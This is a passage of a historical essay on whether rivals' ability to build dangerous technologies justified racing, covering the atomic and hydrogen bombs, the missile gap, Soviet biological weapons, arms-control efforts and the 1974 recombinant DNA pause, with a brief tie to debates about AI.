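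Fear of Germany peaked in the middle of 1942. In June, Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans expected to have any. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work. Compton assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own, which was sensible but also suited his wish to speed up the American program.

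### What Germany was doing

By the end of 1939, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had calculated that chain reactions might be possible and noted that pure uranium-235 could serve as an explosive. In 1940, his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker saw that a reactor would produce another explosive, now called plutonium. But Germany was winning the war without new weapons, so there seemed little need for an atomic bomb.

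That changed in the winter of 1941–42, after the Soviet counterattack and the German declaration of war on the United States. The army's weapons office asked the scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and not be ready soon. The office decided to keep the research at laboratory scale. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* recounts that Heisenberg expressed his doubts at a meeting with Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942, and that Germany dropped the idea of a bomb. Speer put the money into the V-2 rocket instead.

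Compton wrote his alarmed memo in the same month. The Manhattan Project formally began two months later, after Germany had dropped out of the race.

Popp and colleagues compare the size of the American and German projects. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The German project cost an estimated 10 million marks over the whole war, about as much as the electricity bill for one of the American uranium plants. Germany produced less than 14 tons of uranium metal during the war, while a single American research reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tons.

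Historians still argue about whether German scientists tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree, because nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function, which Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days. They say Germany never started a bomb program. Still, they think that if it had begun an aggressive one by about mid-1940, it might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944, though the odds would have been very low.

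### How the Allies found out

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It could follow Heisenberg's movements easily and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. Peierls had also found that physicists were still publishing plenty of research on other subjects in German journals, which suggested that Germany had no bomb project. Flerov had used similar reasoning when he inferred from the silence in American journals that there was an American one.

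In January 1944, General Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote that the Allies could not disregard it until they had explained away every report that pointed to one. His worry was reasonable, since a hidden project and no project can look the same from outside. That March, Oppenheimer was similarly wary of a German paper that seemed to show how far behind the Germans were, and warned that they might have published it to deceive the Allies.

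But Groves wanted something close to proof that a secret project did not exist, which spies could not give him while Germany was still fighting. Other officials were becoming less worried. In February 1944, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". When he briefed some of the same men in June, he described the race in the past tense.

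The best evidence came from Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for German nuclear work. In November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers in Strasbourg. According to HistoryNet, they included correspondence with Heisenberg. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies seized the German scientists and their equipment the following spring.

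### Why the work went on

The American project sped up as the German threat disappeared. Two of the three big plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, started up in December 1944 and February 1945. Carr describes how 200 construction workers at the Trinity site that spring worked 30 days in a row, took a short break, and did it again. On May 7, roughly nine hours after Germany surrendered, the laboratory rehearsed the test with about 100 tons of TNT.

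The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project because he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. He began to have doubts soon after he arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that when he saw how much effort the Americans needed to build the bomb, he realized that the Germans could hardly manage it. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that they had found a shortcut.

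That March, Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, says that he may not be quoting Groves exactly but that the meaning was clear. At the time, thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Late in 1944, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. They dropped the accusation but forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and Wellerstein says that he was the only scientist to go.

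Rotblat wrote that the most common reason others stayed was scientific curiosity, since they had spent years on the theory and wanted to see whether it worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let somebody else decide how to use it. He was writing from memory 40 years later, and he was explaining the choices of people who had chosen differently. Of the reasons he gave, only the argument about Japan is a reason for the project to continue, and it doesn't depend on a race.

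Officials also had new reasons to build the bomb. In April 1945, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help win the war sooner and save American lives. He also wrote that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, it would be much safer and world peace would be more likely. This argument for staying ahead depended only on the prospect that someone else would eventually build a bomb, so it still applied without Germany as a rival.

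Some of the scientists in Chicago drew the opposite conclusion from the same prospect. In June 1945, a committee under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning refugee from Germany, sent the government the Franck Report. The committee argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb for more than a few years, because other countries had capable physicists and the basic facts were widely known. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent one. It suggested first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before foreign observers. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

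Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the project, served on Franck's committee. In July, he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. They wrote that they had feared a German atomic attack, and that Germany's defeat had removed that danger. Truman probably never saw the petition. Wellerstein argues that Szilard's later opposition was consistent with his earlier support, because the project's purpose had changed.

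### Was it worth insuring against?

Einstein came to regret his letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would "have never lifted a finger". But he couldn't have known that in 1939. The Germans had not yet decided whether to build a bomb, and a bomb in Hitler's hands was about as bad an outcome as anyone could imagine. That danger justified precautions even if a German bomb was unlikely, and Germany's later failure didn't make those precautions a mistake. Given what the Allies knew up to 1942, they were right to find out whether a bomb was possible and to start building one.

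The critics have a stronger case about what came later. Insurance against a German bomb made sense only while Germany might build one, and by the end of 1943 the Allies had good evidence that this was very unlikely. Groves could still argue that even a small chance justified the cost. By May 1945 that chance was zero, and the project was close to finishing a weapon no longer needed to deter Germany. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the project had so much momentum that stopping was out of the question. Ending the war with Japan early may have been a good enough reason to continue, but it was a separate reason, and the men in charge never asked whether they would have started the project for it.

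One drawback of building the bomb as insurance was that it led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project. Stalin had approved a small uranium project in 1942. After Hiroshima, he made it an urgent priority and put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge. Groves had guessed that the Soviets would need about 20 years to build a bomb. They tested one on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It was a close copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

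The Soviets had the design because of spies. Carr counts four at Los Alamos. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had worked with Peierls in Britain. In 1942, the two had surveyed German journals for signs of a bomb project and found little to worry about. The historian David Holloway has estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union would still have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so the spies probably saved it a few years.

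Hiroshima may have mattered more than the stolen designs, because it proved that a bomb could be built. The Germans had given up partly because they doubted that anyone could build one during the war. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually anyway, since its physicists had understood fission before the war. But Flerov's letter and the spies' reports helped persuade Stalin to start in 1942, and both were about Allied work, which the Allies had begun because they feared Germany.

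## Did the United States have to build the hydrogen bomb?

The hydrogen bomb that the Berkeley physicists discussed in 1942 would use a fission bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium. A fission bomb becomes impractical above a certain size, but a hydrogen bomb has no upper limit because designers can keep adding deuterium, which is cheap.

Physicists had still made little progress on the hydrogen bomb when, on September 23, 1949, Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. For the next four months, a small group of American officials and scientists argued over whether to respond with a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. Some of the country's best physicists opposed building it even though a rival might, and they put their reasons in writing.

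The debate was secret, and many participants knew very little. McGeorge Bundy (1982), a former national security adviser to President Kennedy, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had.

### The advice against it

At the end of October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear weapons program, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists whether to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and its members included Fermi, Rabi and Conant. None of the eight members who attended supported an all-out effort to build the bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

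They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. They supported nuclear weapons in general and wanted more uranium and plutonium, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and tests of "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

The committee objected to the Super because of its size. It would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and destroy 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. Using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, and hoped this example would put some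 limits on total war.

The six also considered that the Russians might build one anyway, and didn't believe an American program would deter them. If the Soviet Union ever used a Super, they wrote, the United States could hit back about as hard with its large stock of atomic bombs. They were mainly rejecting the first-place premise. They also thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have the weapon within a decade, but their argument didn't depend on that.

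Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate opinion, which called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the president say publicly that it would be wrong to start developing it, and at the same time invite other countries to join a solemn pledge not to build one.

Fermi and Rabi thought this pledge could work without inspectors. The committee had agreed that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, and they thought the United States would very probably detect a test. It had just detected the first Soviet atomic test without entering Soviet territory, and the explosion of a Super would be far bigger. They also thought the existing American bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets cheated.

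### The case for it

Teller had wanted to build the Super since the war. In October 1945, he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that people could only delay it by some years. After the Soviet test, he and the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied for a crash program. Their main ally in the government was Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had already told his colleagues that an intensive effort was "the way to stay ahead".

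Strauss (1949) argued for building the bomb in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He wrote that the Russians knew the principle and might have started work years earlier. He thought "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds, and that the Kremlin wouldn't believe an American promise not to build the bomb. If the United States made that promise and later changed its mind, he warned, the Soviets might take the reversal as a sign that it was planning to attack.

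The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. They thought these considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote President Truman a letter that answered the advisers point by point. He thought they contradicted themselves by calling the Super a completely different kind of weapon while also saying that ordinary atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to it. By his count, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might. He also saw no moral difference between one enormous explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and cited the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo.

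The moral point is a good one, but the contradiction is less serious than McMahon made it sound. A country can deter an attack even if it can destroy fewer square miles than its enemy, as long as it can destroy enough. McMahon also acknowledged that the Soviet Union was said to have only two or three cities big enough to need a Super, and described American cities as "made-to-order" for one. This suggests that the United States would be worse off if both countries had the weapon than if neither did.

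McMahon agreed that American cities were the most threatened, but he didn't trust the Soviets to keep what he called "a mere paper pledge". The United States had insisted since 1946 that any agreement on atomic weapons must include strict controls, and he saw no reason to ask for less now. He granted that a full test of a Super would be hard to miss. But he argued that finding out the Russians nearly had the weapon would be no use if by then the United States was too far behind to get it first.

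### "Can the Russians do it?"

The Atomic Energy Commission normally took responsibility for developing new weapons, but it told Truman that it couldn't settle this question by itself (AEC, 1949). Its members opposed going ahead by three to two. Truman appointed a committee of three: the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who was against the crash program; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who was for it; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson.

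Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but couldn't understand why they thought American restraint might lead Stalin to hold back too. Bundy, a friend of Oppenheimer's and generally on his side, says neither man ever gave a solid reason for this hope. By January 19, before the committee of three had reported, Truman had decided that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense". Newspapers had begun to write about the Super, and he wanted to act before the public debate got going.

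On January 31, 1950, the three men recommended to Truman that the United States go ahead, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they all nodded, he said, "we have no choice." The story comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterward, so the words may not be exact.

If the story is right, Truman asked only whether the Russians could build the bomb. The nods he got in reply didn't settle whether they would stop if the United States did, or how much it would matter if they had the weapon first for a year or two. The nods supported a weak form of the inevitability premise, and Truman treated it as the whole argument.

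In his low-key public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said he had told the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In his letter to Lilienthal, among the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, he asked the commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible. In March, he secretly ordered an all-out effort. Nobody yet knew how to build a Super. As late as August, Los Alamos scientists wrote in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) that it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible.

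Nobody seems to have presented the Fermi–Rabi pledge to Truman as a serious option. Bundy found no record that anyone asked the two physicists to elaborate on it, and the advisers obeyed the secrecy rules while supporters of the bomb lobbied. Oppenheimer had warned Kennan that any arms control plan less strict than the existing American proposal would be too divisive to get through the government in time. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, racing or giving up the weapon alone, but blames him for not asking for a third.

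### Was the Soviet Union going to build it anyway?

The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb when Americans were debating whether to build theirs. Goncharov, a Russian physicist who worked on Soviet hydrogen bombs, traces the idea to a memo of September 22, 1945, to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, on the possible use of an atomic bomb's heat to set off fusion. According to sakharov.space's *Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*, the government assigned a group of Moscow physicists to design a hydrogen bomb in June 1948. By August, a young member of the group, Andrei Sakharov, had come up with the "layer cake", a bomb with alternating layers of fission and fusion fuel. That was more than a year before the first Soviet atomic test and the American debate that followed.

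So Truman's order did not start the Soviet program. Earlier American work may have helped start it, since Soviet intelligence had reported that physicists in the United States were studying the Super, and Goncharov says that espionage aided the early Soviet theory. But by 1949 the United States could no longer prevent that by holding back.

Sakharov later became the Soviet Union's most famous dissident, which makes his support for the American hawks' argument unusually credible. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them. If the Americans had suspended or given up their work, he thought, Soviet leaders would have seen either a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have tried to exploit it in both cases. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that he also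 dismissed the Fermi–Rabi proposal.

Sakharov was a junior physicist at the time and did not take part in Stalin's discussions, so his account is partly guesswork, but it fits what is known about Stalin and the Soviet program. It is strong evidence against the hope that Stalin would follow a good example, but weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi, whose plan did not rely on his goodwill. If Stalin refused the pledge, the United States could start building a few months late, and if he signed it and cheated, he would eventually have to test.

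The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes Sakharov as saying he worked on the Soviet bomb out of an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". Looking back, he called his position in those years "practically a mirror image" of Teller's. Each man thought the bomb would be safer in his own country's hands. Sakharov later compared the Soviet state to a cancer cell, so he came to think he had been wrong about this, but at the time his certainty did as much as Teller's to keep the race going.

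### Could the United States have waited?

The first Soviet hydrogen bomb test came less than a year after the first American one, though the two devices were very different. Supporters of Truman's decision often cited the short gap, and Strauss thought that if the United States had begun only after the Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Device |
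|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb, but over 50 tons in weight |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Largest bomb powered by fission alone |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 400 kilotons | Sakharov's layer cake, small enough for a bomber |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb readily adaptable for aircraft |
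| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, dropped from a bomber |

Mike used an idea that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had come up with in early 1951, which let a small fission explosion ignite an arbitrarily large amount of fusion fuel. The layer cake could not do this, and its designers could not have scaled it to the megaton range. Unlike Mike, Joe 4 was a usable weapon, but it was less powerful than King, which the Americans had tested nine months earlier. The Soviets didn't test a design comparable to Mike until three years after it.

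Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, used these dates to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed his advisers' advice. York (1975) published the argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and expanded it in his book *The Advisors*. He supposes that the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs, including by boosting, and that the Soviets ignore this restraint and test Joe 4 in August 1953, as they did.

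At that point, York thinks, the United States would have detected fusion in the Soviet test and started a crash program. The real program took 33 months from Truman's announcement to the Mike test. At the same speed, the delayed program would have run an equivalent test around April 1956. York expects it would have gone a little faster, because by then physicists had better computers and would have learned from the boosting tests. He puts the American test between September 1955 and April 1956.

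In York's "worst plausible" case, the Soviets would still have tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, leaving the United States at most about five months behind. York thinks they would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958. In reality, Mike had shown them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to how it worked. Late in 1952, Beria told Kurchatov that the Americans seemed to have tested such a device, and urged him to "marshal every effort" to finish the layer cake.

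The American date is the weakest part of this reconstruction. In *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, Wellerstein (2012) asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash program. They had it while finishing calculations for a 1951 test that the United States had planned in response to the first Soviet bomb. Scientists starting in 1953 might have found the idea in six months or missed it for years. The Soviet side is similarly uncertain. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, it is still unclear how Soviet physicists arrived at the same design so quickly, so it is hard to know how much longer they would have taken without the Mike test.

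Even if York is too optimistic, and only the Soviets would have had true hydrogen bombs for two years, Stalin's successors seem unlikely to have started a war because of that advantage. They would still have needed several years to go from one successful test to a large stockpile. In 1955, according to Wellerstein, the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 200, and the Americans also had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. By the cube-root rule, the bomb that the Soviets tested that November would have destroyed only about twice the area that King could.

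York's reconstruction is also the best available answer to McMahon's question about the pledge. If the Soviets had signed it and then tested Joe 4, the United States would probably have had enough warning. But the pledge would have needed to distinguish clearly between a Super and a boosted bomb. The Americans wanted to keep testing boosting, which involves some fusion, and Joe 4 was somewhere between the two, so the Soviets could have argued that it didn't break the pledge. Bundy's version, a ban on any test with enough fusion for other countries to detect, might have avoided that dispute, but the Americans would have had to give up some tests they wanted.

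York also considered a much happier possibility, that a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. They were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. York thought the chance of this was much less than even, but that the benefit would be great enough to justify a small risk.

Bundy accepts York's technical argument but not the political one. A president who had given up the Super and then had to announce an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terribly politically, even if the country was safe. That may explain why Truman felt he had no choice, but it is a different reason from the one the Joint Chiefs gave him. On national security, York's case is stronger. The Soviet Union was very likely to build a hydrogen bomb, and the United States probably would have had to build one eventually, but it didn't have to start in January 1950.

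### The missile gap

York came to see the hydrogen bomb as part of a pattern. In the preface to his book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he wrote that American policies had made the arms race substantially faster than the country's security required. American officials had at least been right in 1949 that a Soviet program existed, but in the late 1950s they feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.

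The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs by 1960 and 500 by 1962. When John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960, he accused the Eisenhower administration of letting a "missile gap" open up.

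Eisenhower had reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, because American U-2 spy planes hadn't found them. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights over it ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. That August, the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number of operational launchers was apparently about four, fewer than the United States had.

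By then, Kennedy was already building more missiles. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but in March Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and expand production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 656 missiles on submarines. Not all of these missiles were a response to the imaginary gap, since Eisenhower had started both programs and the Air Force wanted many more Minutemen than it got.

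McNamara said in 1967 that the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. In 1961, he explained, the Soviets had the capacity to build a much bigger missile force, and although he had no evidence that they intended to, he had felt obliged to insure against it. He thought the American buildup had encouraged the Soviets to expand their own forces. By the end of the decade, the Soviets had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

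## Have states ever given up a dangerous technology that rivals could build?

American fears of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and of a missile gap each concerned one rival and one weapon. The inevitability premise is broader, since people apply it to any dangerous technology that somebody could build.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the idea its strongest general form in *The Future of Humanity*. He proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that as long as scientific and technological work doesn't "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". If nobody funds one route to a capability, someone may reach it by another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

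Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to achieve. Or people might be able to develop one but never do so, even though science continues. He also allows that funding decisions can affect when a capability arrives, and that people who have it may never use it.

The conjecture has no deadline, so no historical example can refute it. If nobody has built something in 80 years, somebody may still build it in 500. But the lack of a deadline also means the conjecture gives little support to racing, because to justify a race, people need to believe that a rival will build the technology fairly soon even if they hold back.

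Some people believe something like this about AI. Mechanize, a company that wants "the full automation of the economy", published a post called "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago sums up the post's message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them", and replies that people can still influence which technologies come first. Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with that reply, since he thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive.

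### Biological weapons

The United States had spent 25 years developing biological weapons when President Richard Nixon renounced them on November 25, 1969. The program had just reached fruition, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. The United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years and kept only its research on defenses.

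Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to promise the same. He said publicly that their effects were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, and that they might cause global epidemics. The government also had more self-interested reasons. Commanders couldn't rely on germs in battle, because they take days to make people ill and the weather affects how far they spread. Biological weapons are also cheap compared with nuclear weapons, so by perfecting them the United States risked showing poorer countries how to threaten it. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anybody used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em", which suggests he didn't think the country needed biological weapons to deter such an attack.

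In April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was already violating the treaty when it signed. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and sometime between 1969 and 1971 its leaders decided to start a much larger program using genetic engineering. They set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organization but reported to the military, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. In addition to five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under civilian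 cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Zilinskas lists 15 agents that the new program turned into weapons, including smallpox, plague and several diseases of livestock. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* says the program's capabilities were far beyond those of any other known program.

Soviet supporters of the program also argued that their rivals would build such weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that Soviet biology was falling behind the West. Zilinskas thinks he persuaded the leadership by arguing that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Several scientists from the program said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to gain power and money for science. He supposedly said that the Central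 Committee would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of Soviet biological weapons, faced officers who thought the weapons were useless now that the country had a growing nuclear arsenal. Nixon held a similar view. Zilinskas suggests that Smirnov won the officers over by claiming that the United States had merely moved its program to universities and private companies.

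The claim that the Americans were still doing offensive research was false, but many people in the Soviet program may have believed it. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Soviet Union had to do this research because the Americans were doing it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the claim was false, but they did not necessarily tell the people below them.

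American intelligence had made the problem worse in the late 1960s with a secret disinformation campaign suggesting that the United States had a hidden biological weapons program. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg call this "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also think Soviet officials made more anthrax weapons because they wrongly believed American factories were increasing their own output, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

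So the Soviet Union was partly racing against a country that had dropped out. It might have expanded its program anyway, since its generals tended to copy any new Western military technology, worried about a war with China as well as the United States, and had a good chance of keeping the work secret. Nobody outside Russia can settle this while the archives are closed. Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with scientists whose clearances were too low for them to know how the leaders decided.

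In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992 and ordered it closed. Russia promised to let American and British officials visit the facilities, but the military institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2016. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to denying that the offensive program had ever existed.

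### Was the United States worse off for stopping?

Biological weapons give opponents of unilateral restraint one of their strongest examples. The United States gave up its biological weapons program, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, broke it immediately and built the largest biological weapons program in history.

It is much harder to say what the United States lost. American germ weapons could not have destroyed Soviet ones or protected anyone from them. Vaccines, medicines and masks might have protected people, and Nixon had kept the research on those. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet planners might have wanted to spread smallpox or plague among Americans who had survived a nuclear war, but deterrence would already have failed by then, and an American biological arsenal would not have helped the survivors.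 Continuing the American program would also have given Ovchinnikov and Smirnov's argument a basis in fact.

The stronger complaint is that the United States didn't know what it was facing. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence on the Soviet program in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". Soviet scientists were then developing strains of bacteria that resisted common antibiotics, and Zilinskas believes NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack. If they had known more, they could have spent more on defenses. Perhaps American scientists would have understood the danger better if they had still been making such weapons. But better spying and a larger defensive program would have addressed the problem more directly.

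Nobody fought the war in which biological weapons would have mattered most, so the United States may have been lucky. But on the available evidence, the inevitability premise was true of the Soviet Union and still wasn't a good reason for the United States to keep its weapons. The first-place premise failed because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little to gain from having the best biological weapons.

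### The plan to control atomic energy

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for preventing a nuclear arms race. An international authority would control uranium mining and own or manage all the plants that could make material for bombs. Because governments couldn't have such plants, inspections would have been simpler: inspectors wouldn't have had to guess whether a government meant to use its uranium plant for electricity or for bombs. Baruch also wanted to punish violators without letting any country veto the punishment.

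The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first. Each country had a reasonable objection to the other's plan. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open up their country and stop their own project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check whether anyone was cheating.

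The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past a Soviet veto in the Security Council. During the negotiations, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini, and Soviet scientists kept working on a bomb of their own.

International control of the bomb was probably impossible with Stalin, because he had already made building one an urgent priority and had an American design to copy. But the American and Soviet governments also disagreed about who should take the first risk, and that kind of dispute could prevent an agreement even between countries that wanted one.

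### The bans on nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had more success in halting nuclear tests. By the late 1950s, fallout from tests such as Castle Bravo had alarmed people around the world, and all three countries had stopped testing by the end of November 1958. With no treaty or inspectors, each relied on its own instruments to detect the others' explosions. These worked well for tests in the air but much less well for small underground ones, which could look like earthquakes.

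The moratorium lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it began the next day or so. The United States resumed two weeks later. In October, the Soviet Union set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. A large series of tests takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been getting ready while their government was still observing the moratorium.

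The treaty that the three countries signed in August 1963 has lasted far longer. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. Negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a year were needed to police underground tests. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets offered three. Leaving those tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspectors, because each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. Fermi and Rabi had counted on the same kind of detection for their proposed hydrogen bomb pledge.

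None of the three has exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since. France and China did not sign, and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the Americans and Soviets both carried out more tests after it than before. They had given up the dirtiest way of testing bombs, which was easier because they could still test underground.

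### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that someone might put tumor virus genes or genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that could escape and infect people.

No government ordered the pause and nobody inspected laboratories. But few groups could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. Apparently nobody broke it. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, including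 the use of weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, but that a few experiments should stay off limits. The National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules the following year, and loosened them later as the dangers came to seem smaller.

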